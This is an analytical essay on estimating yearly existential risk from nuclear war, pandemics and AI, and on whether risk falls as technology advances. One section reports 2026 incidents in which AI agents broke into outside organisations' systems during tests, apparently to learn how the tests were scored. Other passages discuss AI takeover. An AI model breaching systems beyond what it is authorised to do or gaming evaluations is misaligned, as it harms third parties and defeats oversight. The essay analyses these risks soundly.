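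People usually estimate the extinction risk from nuclear war by multiplying the chance that a war starts by the chance that it then kills everyone. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues observe that if one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from all natural causes. But 1962 was an exceptional year, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption.

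The second factor is the hard one. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) explains that a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. Ord knew of no scientifically established way for a war with current arsenals to do that, which is one reason his nuclear estimate is only 1 in 1,000. He expected the arsenals to grow, perhaps greatly.

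The estimated risk of a large nuclear war is much higher than that of extinction. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risk, surveyed nuclear experts and superforecasters on the chance of a nuclear conflict killing more than ten million people by 2045. The experts put it at 5% and the superforecasters at 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year. If the experts' rate and Ord's are both right, about one such war in 250 would be an existential catastrophe.

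The tournament's extinction figures imply a much deadlier kind of war. Its superforecasters gave nuclear extinction by 2100 a 0.074% chance, and its domain experts 0.55%. Set against the later survey, those figures imply that a nuclear war would kill everyone roughly one time in 50 according to the superforecasters, or one in 35 according to the experts. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different participants. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also pointed out that the experts' figure for extinction is more than five times Ord's for existential catastrophe, even though the latter is the broader category. The commenter thought that the forecasters had listed the right considerations but still arrived at too high a number, and the implied severity supports that complaint.

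### Pandemics

At least three pandemics since 1900 (the influenza of 1918, HIV/AIDS and Covid-19) have killed more than ten million people each, a rate of a little over 2% a year. But even the 1918 influenza killed only a few per cent of humanity, and the limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived apply partly to natural pathogens. Ord estimates that the risk from engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the risk from natural ones.

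The historical argument doesn't apply to engineered pathogens, because somebody could design them to be worse than anything in nature. Ord says that new techniques in biology soon become available to people with less skill and simpler laboratories. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but as more people become able to, the chance grows that one of them will want to. Accidents add to the danger. Ord thinks the record of pathogens escaping from laboratories is worse than most people realise, and he considers it an open question whether Covid began with such an escape.

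The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at only 0.01%, or about 0.00013% a year. Ord's yearly rate is about 260 times higher, though it also covers collapse and dystopia. The superforecasters' estimate received less scrutiny than their others because it came from a survey held after the main tournament. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the main tournament left out extinction from pathogens because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

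More recent forecasts cover smaller epidemics and the effect of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% for the year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached several specified capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The increase is a judgement about what such a test result would mean in practice and has not been observed.

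*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives similar estimates, using a model that combines historical cases, expert judgement and the record of comparable events. The model covers only attacks by individuals acting alone. In it, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI systems increase by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also help them plan an attack. This increase adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, or one person in 6,000 worldwide.

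These studies help show where estimates of extinction risk differ. If the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths is the baseline 0.3%, Ord's estimate implies that about one in nine such epidemics would become an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' estimate implies that one in 2,300 would kill everyone. At 1.5% a year, the proportions are one in 44 and one in 12,000. One in nine looks very high for the epidemics people have in mind for 2028. But Ord's figure covers a century in which he expects biotechnology to become far more powerful, so it may be reasonable as an average and still too high for this decade.

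### Disasters that would not kill everyone

According to the tournament's forecasts, a catastrophe that leaves survivors is much more likely than extinction. If the superforecasters' rates held for a thousand years, the chance of extinction would be about 12%, but the chance of losing more than a tenth of humanity at least once would be 70%. At the experts' rates, the chances would be 55% and 94%. A catastrophe from which people eventually recover isn't existential, but it could still ruin a reflection.

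One way is through emergency rule. After the Reichstag fire of February 1933, the German government suspended civil liberties by a decree that stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945. A government that took control of food, movement and communication after a nuclear war would have better reasons, but might find it just as easy to keep its new powers. Its successors might continue to deliberate about values, but within limits it had set.

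Another risk is that civilization recovers with worse values. The groups most likely to survive a collapse may be those with weapons, strict discipline or remote territory, none of which has much to do with moral insight. Their descendants could rebuild cities and laboratories within a few centuries and still see open moral inquiry as a luxury that had weakened the old world. But a catastrophe can also lead to better values. The Second World War, for example, was followed by the United Nations and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

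The survivors could also lose the institutions that made the long reflection possible, such as a treaty against settling space, the inspectors who enforce it, or a tradition of scholarship. Institutions can decay even without a disaster. Ord reports a hypothesis that the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention performed poorly during Covid because they hadn't needed to use their skills for decades. He also noticed that people united against the threat for only a few months before old political divisions returned. A society that had reflected peacefully for 500 years would have even less practice at responding to emergencies.

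These possibilities raise the rate at which a reflection would fail. Write *e* for the yearly rate of extinction, *c* for the yearly rate of catastrophes of any kind, including extinction, and *q* for the chance that a survivable catastrophe permanently ends or corrupts the reflection. The reflection then fails at a yearly rate of *e* + *q*(*c* − *e*). Nobody has a good estimate of *q*, but with the superforecasters' figures for *e* and *c*, a value of about one in eight is enough for survivable catastrophes to double the failure rate. If *q* is one in four, the chance of completing a thousand years falls to 67%, from 88% when counting only extinction.

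A less severe disaster would only interrupt the reflection, but the delay would expose humanity to more risk. If rebuilding took 300 years, the survivors would meanwhile face about a 4% chance of extinction at the superforecasters' rate, and a 28% chance of another survivable catastrophe.

### How far the estimates differ

The pseudonymous blogger titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that answers to questions about extinction often vary by many orders of magnitude, even among experts. Medians hide this variation, and although the tournament reported fairly narrow margins around its medians, those margins show how precisely the organisers had estimated each group's median, not how sure any forecaster was.

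When someone estimates many risks with large errors, the highest estimate is likely to be too high, because overestimated risks are more likely to top the list. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. It applies more to Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics than to his estimate for asteroids, for which there is real data. The size of the correction needed depends on the size of the errors, which nobody knows.

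Very low estimates have limited influence on the risk for the next year. Someone who gives 90% probability to Grilo's estimate for war and 10% to Ord's nuclear figure should put the yearly risk at about a tenth of Ord's, because Grilo's number adds almost nothing to the average. As with any uncertain rate, the low estimate matters more over very long periods. The same person should expect a 90% chance of surviving a million years of this danger.

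The table converts the main estimates to yearly rates. Engineered pandemics make up the largest part of Ord's total for the dangers in this section, and the two estimates of their worst outcomes differ by a factor of about 260.

| Danger | What counts | Source | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | Extinction | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, probable limit | Below 0.0011% |
| Natural causes | Existential catastrophe | Ord | 0.0001% |
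| War of any kind | Extinction | Grilo | Far below 0.0000001% |
| Nuclear war | Extinction | Tournament superforecasters; experts | 0.001%; 0.007% |
| Nuclear war | Existential catastrophe | Ord | 0.001% |
| Nuclear war | Over 10 million deaths | Later survey, superforecasters; experts | 0.05%; 0.25% |
| Engineered pathogens | Extinction | Tournament superforecasters | 0.00013% |
| Engineered pandemics | Existential catastrophe | Ord | 0.034% |
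| Human-caused epidemic | Over 100,000 deaths | Forecasting Research Institute, baseline; with more capable AI | 0.3%; 1.5% |
| All causes, including AI | Extinction | Tournament superforecasters; experts | 0.013%; 0.08% |
| All causes, including AI | Over a tenth of humanity dies | Tournament superforecasters; experts | 0.12%; 0.29% |
| All causes, including AI | Existential catastrophe | Ord | 0.18% |

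## Yearly risk from AI systems while values are unsettled

In Ord's estimates, unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, poses an existential risk of about 0.11% a year, more than half of the total from all sources. But a constant rate describes AI risk badly, because much of the danger probably lies in a short period when developers build systems more capable than any human. A society that had stopped before that period or come through it would face a very different yearly risk from one in the middle of it.

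### State risk and transition risk

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the danger as an irreversible loss of human control over AI and divides it into two parts. State risk comes from having a system in use. Transition risk, which Gan calls step hazard, comes from building a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. In the model, transition risk depends on how far capability advances, not how fast.

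Put capability on a scale from 0 to 1, and write *C* for the current level and *v* for the speed at which it rises. Leaving aside any protection from safety research, the hazard rate is

*h* = *a*(*C*) + *b*(*C*) × *v*,

where *a* is the state risk per month at that level and *b* is the transition risk per unit of capability gained. If developers halt progress, *v* is zero and the second term disappears. The first term remains for as long as the existing systems run. Over the whole climb from 0 to 1, the total hazard is

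∫ *a*(*C*)/*v* d*C* + ∫ *b*(*C*) d*C*.

Slower progress means more time at each level, so it raises the first integral and leaves the second unchanged.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that running the current systems carries a 0.1% risk a year and that each new generation adds a one-off risk of 2%. If developers build ten generations in ten years, the total risk is about 19%. If they spread the same ten generations over a century, it rises to about 26%, because people live with the systems for longer. If they build no new generations, the risk over the century is just under 10%. Going slowly is therefore worthwhile only if people use the extra time to make the systems safer, or if haste makes each transition more dangerous, which this example assumes it doesn't.

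### Forecasts for this century

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, collected in May and June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI is to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gives a 2% chance if AI is still no more than a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

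In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the median answer was 5% or 10% for each of three versions of a question about extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Only one version had a time limit, of a hundred years. The answers to the others can't be converted to a yearly rate, because the catastrophe could happen in the next decade or the next millennium.

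The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned participants put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Gan also cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100.

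The last column spreads each forecast evenly over its period:

| Forecast | What counts | Period | Chance | Average yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% | 0.11% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | AI takeover | To 2100 | 25% | 0.37% |
| AI Impacts, researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar | 100 years | 5% | 0.05% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, concerned group | Existential catastrophe | To 2100 | 20% | 0.29% |
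| Forecasting Research Institute, sceptics | Existential catastrophe | To 2100 | 0.12% | 0.0016% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, slow progress, 2026 | Over a tenth of humanity dies | To 2100 | 2% | 0.03% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, rapid progress, 2026 | Over a tenth of humanity dies | To 2100 | 10% | 0.14% |

As with pandemics, risk estimates depend heavily on definitions. A takeover that killed few people would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not count in the 2026 panel's question. The panel expects most disasters to be far smaller. Its median expert gives a 62% chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, which is roughly 4% a year.

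The yearly rates behind these averages also change over time. In the panel's rapid scenario, the median estimates are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, which imply about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.11% a year afterwards. A reflection that began in 2050 would therefore face a lower rate than that scenario's average suggests. In the slow scenario, the yearly rate rises from about 0.02% before 2030 to 0.05% between 2030 and 2050, then falls back to 0.02%. Each figure is the median answer to a separate question, so no single expert necessarily gave all of them.

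A more serious problem is that a forecast "by 2100" combines the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system with the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Someone might think superhuman AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 12.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, which makes their forecast for the century 10%. Spread evenly, that is 0.14% a year, which compounds to a 76% risk over a thousand-year reflection. But if the whole danger lies in a single arrival, the total risk cannot exceed 12.5%, however long the reflection lasts, and a reflection that started after a safe arrival would face none of it.

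### Risk during a rapid takeoff

*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project for regulating American AI companies, gives a much higher figure for a much shorter period. Its worked example covers the takeoff from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed, this takeoff lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. If the government capped each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors, the chance might fall to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group is highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe, and offers the numbers only as an illustration.

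A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39. Spread evenly over 18 months, that is 7.7% a month. Gan fits a more realistic curve to the same judgments by assuming that three-quarters of the danger arises in the upper half of the capability range. AI research speeds up as the systems doing it improve, so they pass through that half in only the last three months. The hazard rate climbs from 0.5% a month at the start to 120% a month at the end, which would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe if it lasted one more month. The even rate is about 16 times too high at the start of the takeoff and about 16 times too low at the end.

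Timing matters just as much for estimates far lower than 75%. If all of Ord's 1 in 10 risk from AI fell within an 18-month takeoff, the average hazard rate during those months would be 7% a year instead of 0.11%, and AI would add no risk for the rest of the century.

The AI Futures Project also gives an example of a legal limit that would require each company to keep existential risk below 1% a month. Three companies at the limit would together create a 30% risk each year and a 97% risk over a decade. The group calls the threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with the American aviation rule, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It argues that even 1% a month might be very hard to achieve during a takeoff. The limit could make sense for a short, unavoidable period, but not for a long reflection. A 90% chance of surviving a thousand years requires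 a yearly risk of about 0.01%, which is about 3,000 times lower than the three companies' combined risk.

Enforcing any such limit would require quantitative risk estimates, which assessors do not yet produce. The group points out that a recent risk report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, contains none. It is also hard to say when a takeover becomes irreversible. An early sign might be that a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centre. A late sign might be that more than a billion people are dead, but by then governments might long since have lost the power to intervene.

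If humanity halted at the start of the takeoff to reflect and kept the first system running, it would face that system's state risk. Gan assumes that state and transition risk are equal at full speed, which makes this state risk 0.235% a month, or 2.8% a year. If nothing reduced that rate, humanity would have only a 6% chance of lasting a century. But the model also includes safety research, which at its usual share of computing power removes 8.3% of the remaining hazard each month. If research continued at that pace, the total risk from an indefinite halt would be less than 3%.

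Neither result is a forecast, because Gan chose the 8.3% to reproduce the 40% in the worked example, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk. Progress would probably also slow as researchers ran out of easier problems. Still, the two results show that a halt could be nearly hopeless or fairly safe for a reflecting society, depending on what people learned about the systems they kept.

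### Incidents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two companies disclosed that their AI agents had acted on outside computer systems without authorisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

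Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

These incidents are evidence that the state risk is above zero. They happened without anyone building a stronger system, and several safeguards failed at once. Because they took place during tests, a halt that also ended such tests would remove some of the exposure. But if the halt left agents running for customers, those agents could still exceed their instructions.

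The incidents do not yield an extinction rate, because the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on how often agents break out and how likely each breakout is to become unstoppable. If ten intrusions happened a year and one in a thousand led to a permanent loss of control, the risk would be 1% a year. If the proportion were one in ten million, the risk would be 0.0001%. With only four known victims, there is almost no evidence about which proportion is closer to the truth. Even if each intrusion had a 44% chance of escalating, there would be a one-in-ten chance that none of the four escalated.

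Counting more incidents would improve estimates of the yearly risk only a little. Seven hundred agents acting together are not 700 independent trials, and companies may not notice or disclose every case. The systems also change, so the record of one generation may not apply to the next. A visible failure can also make later years safer. In the Forecasting Research Institute panel, some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while others did not.

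### The risks that continue without advanced AI

Postponing advanced AI may reduce some risks, but it could also delay help with others. AI that reliably did what people intended might help them prevent wars, stop pandemics and detect hostile AI systems, and those risks continue while humanity waits for it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, asks which arrival date for superintelligence, AI much smarter than the best human minds, would minimize total existential risk.

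The reasoning comes down to a simple formula. Let *A*(*T*) be the chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe if it arrives after *T* years, and let *m* be the yearly risk from everything else until then. Total risk is

1 − [1 − *A*(*T*)] × exp(−*mT*).

There is no term for later dangers, because McAleese assumes that an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to eliminate them.

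McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. After 50 years the risk would be close to 1 in 1,000, which he counts as solving the problem. For the other dangers he uses Ord's estimates. Natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics add about 0.003% a year. Engineered pandemics and other new technologies add about 8% over a century. He treats these technological dangers as transition risks, but the table spreads their risk evenly over time and, for the last row, assumes it continues at the same rate.

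| Years until superintelligence | Risk from its arrival | Total risk, with state risks only | Total risk, with other new technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 41% |
| 25 | 25% | 25% | 27% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 60% |

With these inputs, delay is clearly worthwhile for the first 50 years, because each year lowers the AI risk by far more than it raises other risks. After that, waiting only adds risk. The sharp turning point comes from the assumption that research progresses steadily. If research had diminishing returns, delay would stop being worthwhile once another year lowered the AI risk by less than about a tenth of a percentage point. McAleese concludes that a 1,000-year delay would be tolerable if state risks were the only other danger, but probably unwise given the other technologies that people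 might invent.

One could instead hurry to build superintelligence first, so that it could help with the dangerous technologies that follow. By Ord's figures, facing only AI carries a 10% risk, while facing the other new technologies first and then AI carries about 18%. But hurrying leaves less time for safety research, and if it raised the AI risk above 18%, it would be the riskier choice. McAleese prefers to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development.

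Several of the 2022 inputs have changed:

- **Arrival dates.** McAleese cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for artificial general intelligence was then 2041. By July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032. In the model, an arrival in 2032 instead of 2041 raises total risk from 32% to 41%. But forecasts vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, using a demanding definition. Members of the AI Futures Project have medians between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates coding.
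- **Risk from existing systems.** McAleese treated AI purely as a transition risk, and thought that systems such as GPT-3 were too limited to be a major danger. The incidents of 2026 make it harder to leave out state risk. If capable systems added a hypothetical 0.1% a year while people waited, total risk for an arrival after 50 years would double, from 5% to 9%.
- **The value of a year's research.** One percentage point off a 50% risk reduces the hazard by about 3%. In Gan's scenario, a year of research removes 64% of it. Both numbers rest on judgment, but the gap may partly reflect a real change, since researchers can now study and use far more capable systems.
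- **The separation between AI and other dangers.** Some experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel argued that AI is becoming part of every path to catastrophe. If AI makes engineered pandemics more likely, as the surveys of biological risk suggest, then a delay in AI could reduce some of the risks that the model adds for each year of waiting.

The assumption that an aligned superintelligence would end all other risks is the most doubtful part of the model. The people in control of such a system might not use its power to prevent a war if they had other priorities. McAleese suggests that the first aligned system could prevent later unaligned ones from doing harm, perhaps by becoming the single highest authority in the world. A system with that much power could also lock in its builders' values.

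The yearly risk during a long reflection depends partly on whether AI could protect people before they settle their values. If AI could guard against pandemics and rogue systems while people kept the final say on moral questions, as MacAskill hopes, they could go on reflecting at a low yearly risk. Those dangers would add little to the excess hazard, because settling values would not reduce them much further. If protection required giving fixed aims to an AI system that nobody could later correct, every year of reflection would carry the full risk of going without that protection.

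## Whether the risk falls as technology advances or pauses

The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations across the universe discovering powerful technology, some limiting its use in time and others perishing. Ord and MacAskill's proposal depends on some version of the hypothesis, because they want the long reflection to begin after the risk has fallen.

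People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. They therefore have to explain why the danger would shrink as the power to do harm grows. But a risk that stayed high forever would also be strange. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that the risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below about 0.11% per century, so anyone who puts today's risk at 20% per century already believes that it has risen more than a hundredfold. They can hardly rule out a similarly large fall, though this doesn't show how soon the risk might fall or by how much.

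### Thorstad's model

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, adapts a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to ask when reducing existential risk would be worth astronomically more than other good causes. In the simplest version, every century has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r*, and every catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is then

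*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If existential risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries, compared with 999 at a risk of 0.1%. Even if people survived to complete a thousand-year reflection at the higher risk, they could expect only four more centuries in which to use what they had learned.

Suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* without changing later risks. The chance that the cut saves humanity is *fr*. Surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*, which counts the century itself and everything expected afterwards. The expected benefit is the product of the two, *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth as much as halving a 2% risk, because the greater chance of saving humanity is offset by the shorter future it can expect. Since *f* is at most 1, the benefit cannot exceed *v*, the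 value of one century.

If people instead cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, the cut is worth less when the risk is high. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2%, but only half a year when it is 20%.

Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions to see whether high estimates of risk can be reconciled with an astronomical value for reducing it. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5*v* at a starting risk of 20% and 50*v* at 0.2%. If value grows with the square of the time elapsed, the figures are 4.5*v* and 49,950*v*. Growth therefore increases the value of reducing risk far more on low estimates of risk than on high ones. If value does not grow, even a 10% cut that lasted through every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century at a starting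 risk of 20%.

A time of perils changes the result. Let the risk be *r* for *N* centuries and a much lower *r*ₗ afterwards. Nearly all the value of a cut now comes from the term

*fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*,

where *V* = *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ is the value of the safe future. The middle factor is the chance of surviving the rest of the perilous period, and it shrinks exponentially as that period gets longer. The table uses a perilous risk of 20% per century. Its last three columns give Thorstad's values, in centuries, for a 10% cut in this century's risk.

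| Length of the peril | Chance of surviving it | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reducing risk therefore has astronomical value only if the period of high risk is short and the later risk is very low. A long reflection is realistic only under the same two conditions, but the later risk it can tolerate depends on its length. Thorstad considers a later risk of 1% per century much too high to give risk reduction an astronomical value, yet at that rate a thousand-year reflection would still have a 90% chance of finishing.

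### Wisdom, space and protective technology

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wise enough to handle its power. Bostrom suggests that an optimist could expect prejudice to recede this century and people to get used to thinking about global risks. Ord treats humanity as a single young agent that could acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if the average person did not.

Thorstad finds this too vague to support the huge drop in risk that the hypothesis requires, and tests it on particular virtues, including unity and patience. A country with 5% of the world's population has a reason to protect its own people. If all countries acted as one, those in charge would have a reason to protect at most 20 times as many people, so he expects unity to make risk reduction at most 20 times as important to them. Some parliaments have tried to make government more patient by appointing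 commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters may well reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

The factor of 20 is less discouraging for a long reflection than Thorstad makes it sound. If the risk fell by the same factor, from 20% to 1% per century, a thousand-year reflection would probably succeed. But the risk may not fall in proportion to how much governments care about it. The argument from wisdom is also partly circular here. Proponents want a long reflection because people are not yet wise, so they cannot count on wisdom to make the world safe before the reflection starts.

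Space settlement seems to offer a more concrete kind of protection. Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation would have to become spacefaring, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that space colonisation is the only viable route to long-term survival. Asteroids are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. Thorstad replies that natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, make up only a tiny part of Ord's estimate of the total risk. A few colonists on Mars would do little to protect humanity from a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth, or from people able to carry a pathogen between planets.

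Distance would help more if humanity had spread across many star systems, because nothing travels faster than light and a distant colony might have years of warning. Settling those systems would take many millennia, and Thorstad notes that some writers expect settlement to add dangers, such as wars between colonies. A long reflection is also supposed to postpone such settlement. A society could perhaps keep a base on Mars while it deliberated, but it would give up the wider dispersal that protects best.

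The most familiar hope is that protective technology will reduce the risk. Vaccines and disease surveillance reduce the danger from pathogens, and engineers have made air travel far safer than it was in the 1960s. But airlines became safer by learning from crashes, and humanity couldn't learn from its own extinction. Some safety research is also dangerous. A system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also be used to push one towards it. Ord thinks that developing this technology could be a mistake, since mining companies and armed forces would also have uses for it. Thorstad uses this example to show that moving researchers from consumer products to safety doesn't automatically reduce risk.

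He leaves aside a suggestion he attributes to Bostrom, that advanced AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. This is a large omission, because many people who expect the risk to fall are relying on AI to reduce it. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives reasons for caution. People can copy software onto as many machines as they own, so one AI system could come to dominate all the others, and the paper predicts that the transfer of power would be irreversible. If this is right, AI could make the world safe enough for a long reflection only by taking control of the outcome away from the people reflecting.

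### Paying for safety

Economists have a more exact argument for falling risk. Environmental damage often rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once the country is rich, a pattern called an environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive a similar curve for existential risk. Thorstad, responding to an earlier model by Aschenbrenner alone, thinks this kind of argument is probably the best one for the time of perils hypothesis.

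In the December 2024 version of the growth model, the level of technology, *A*, is the most that society could consume. Society actually consumes *C* = *Ax*, where *x* lies between 0 and 1, and gives up the rest for safety, either by banning dangerous ways of producing things or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

*h* = *kA*^α *x*^β,

where *k* is a constant and β is larger than both α and 1. Better technology raises the hazard, and sacrifice lowers it. Because β exceeds α, a society that kept its consumption fixed and spent every further gain on safety would become steadily safer.

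A planner chooses *x* at each moment to maximize well-being over time, and may discount the future at any positive rate. While people are poor, extra consumption adds a lot to their well-being and their future is worth less, so the planner sacrifices no consumption and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less and they have more to lose, so the planner eventually starts giving up some consumption for safety. In this model, the hazard then begins to fall.

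Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number γ. If γ is above 1, as much of the evidence suggests, consumption can add only a limited amount to well-being, however rich people become. The hazard then falls exponentially, and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ equals 1, the hazard falls in inverse proportion to time, which is too slow to give humanity that chance. If γ is below 1, people always want more consumption badly enough that the hazard levels off above zero.

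Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with technology that grows by 2% a year from 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year, the Stern Review's figure, and choose the other inputs so that the hazard peaks about 25 years from now, at a little below 0.2% a year. In this example, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year advance in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten dangerous years.

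The 2024 version answers one of Thorstad's objections, which was that consumption drove the risk in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, whereas people who worry about engineered pathogens and AI think technology does. The hazard now depends directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new model withstands his criticism. His point about asteroid deflection still partly applies, though, because the condition that β exceeds α is just an assumption that safety can outpace danger. If that condition is false, catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to zero.

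Thorstad's remaining objection is that real governments don't behave like the planner. Safety benefits every country, so each would rather let others pay for it, and politicians with an election in two years have little reason to think about the next century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can reply that their planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future. Even an impatient planner eventually pays for safety, because people value their own lives more as they get richer. But somebody still has to act on everyone's behalf, and there is little evidence that anyone does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its income. They think the true sacrifice is much larger, because regulation also costs money and many other safety measures reduce existential risk as a side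 effect.

### The safest speed

In the latest version of their paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise earlier studies for assuming that a world without technological progress would be perfectly safe. If some risky technology already exists, progress can lower the total risk by producing technical solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for safety sooner. They conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

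If all the danger comes from technology that already exists, moving through the same levels of technology twice as fast halves the total hazard, and stopping at a dangerous level lets the total grow without limit. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions a standoff would presumably end in catastrophe.

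Technology can also advance too slowly. In the model, if technology grows only as a power of time, that power must exceed a threshold for humanity to have any chance of long-term survival. The threshold is five with the example's inputs, so technology would have to grow more than 32-fold each time the elapsed time doubled. A society that allowed only a small, steady flow of inventions while it reflected would fall short of this.

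Transition risk comes from new inventions themselves. If each invention carries a fixed risk, as in the economist Charles Jones's models of dangerous technology, inventing faster doesn't change the total. If haste makes each invention more dangerous, for example because people have less time to test it, faster progress adds risk. The 2024 version examined transition risk with a formula in which no progress meant no hazard, so complete stagnation was the safest path. The 2025 version considers state risk and transition risk together. According to 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, the safest growth rate may then be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive."

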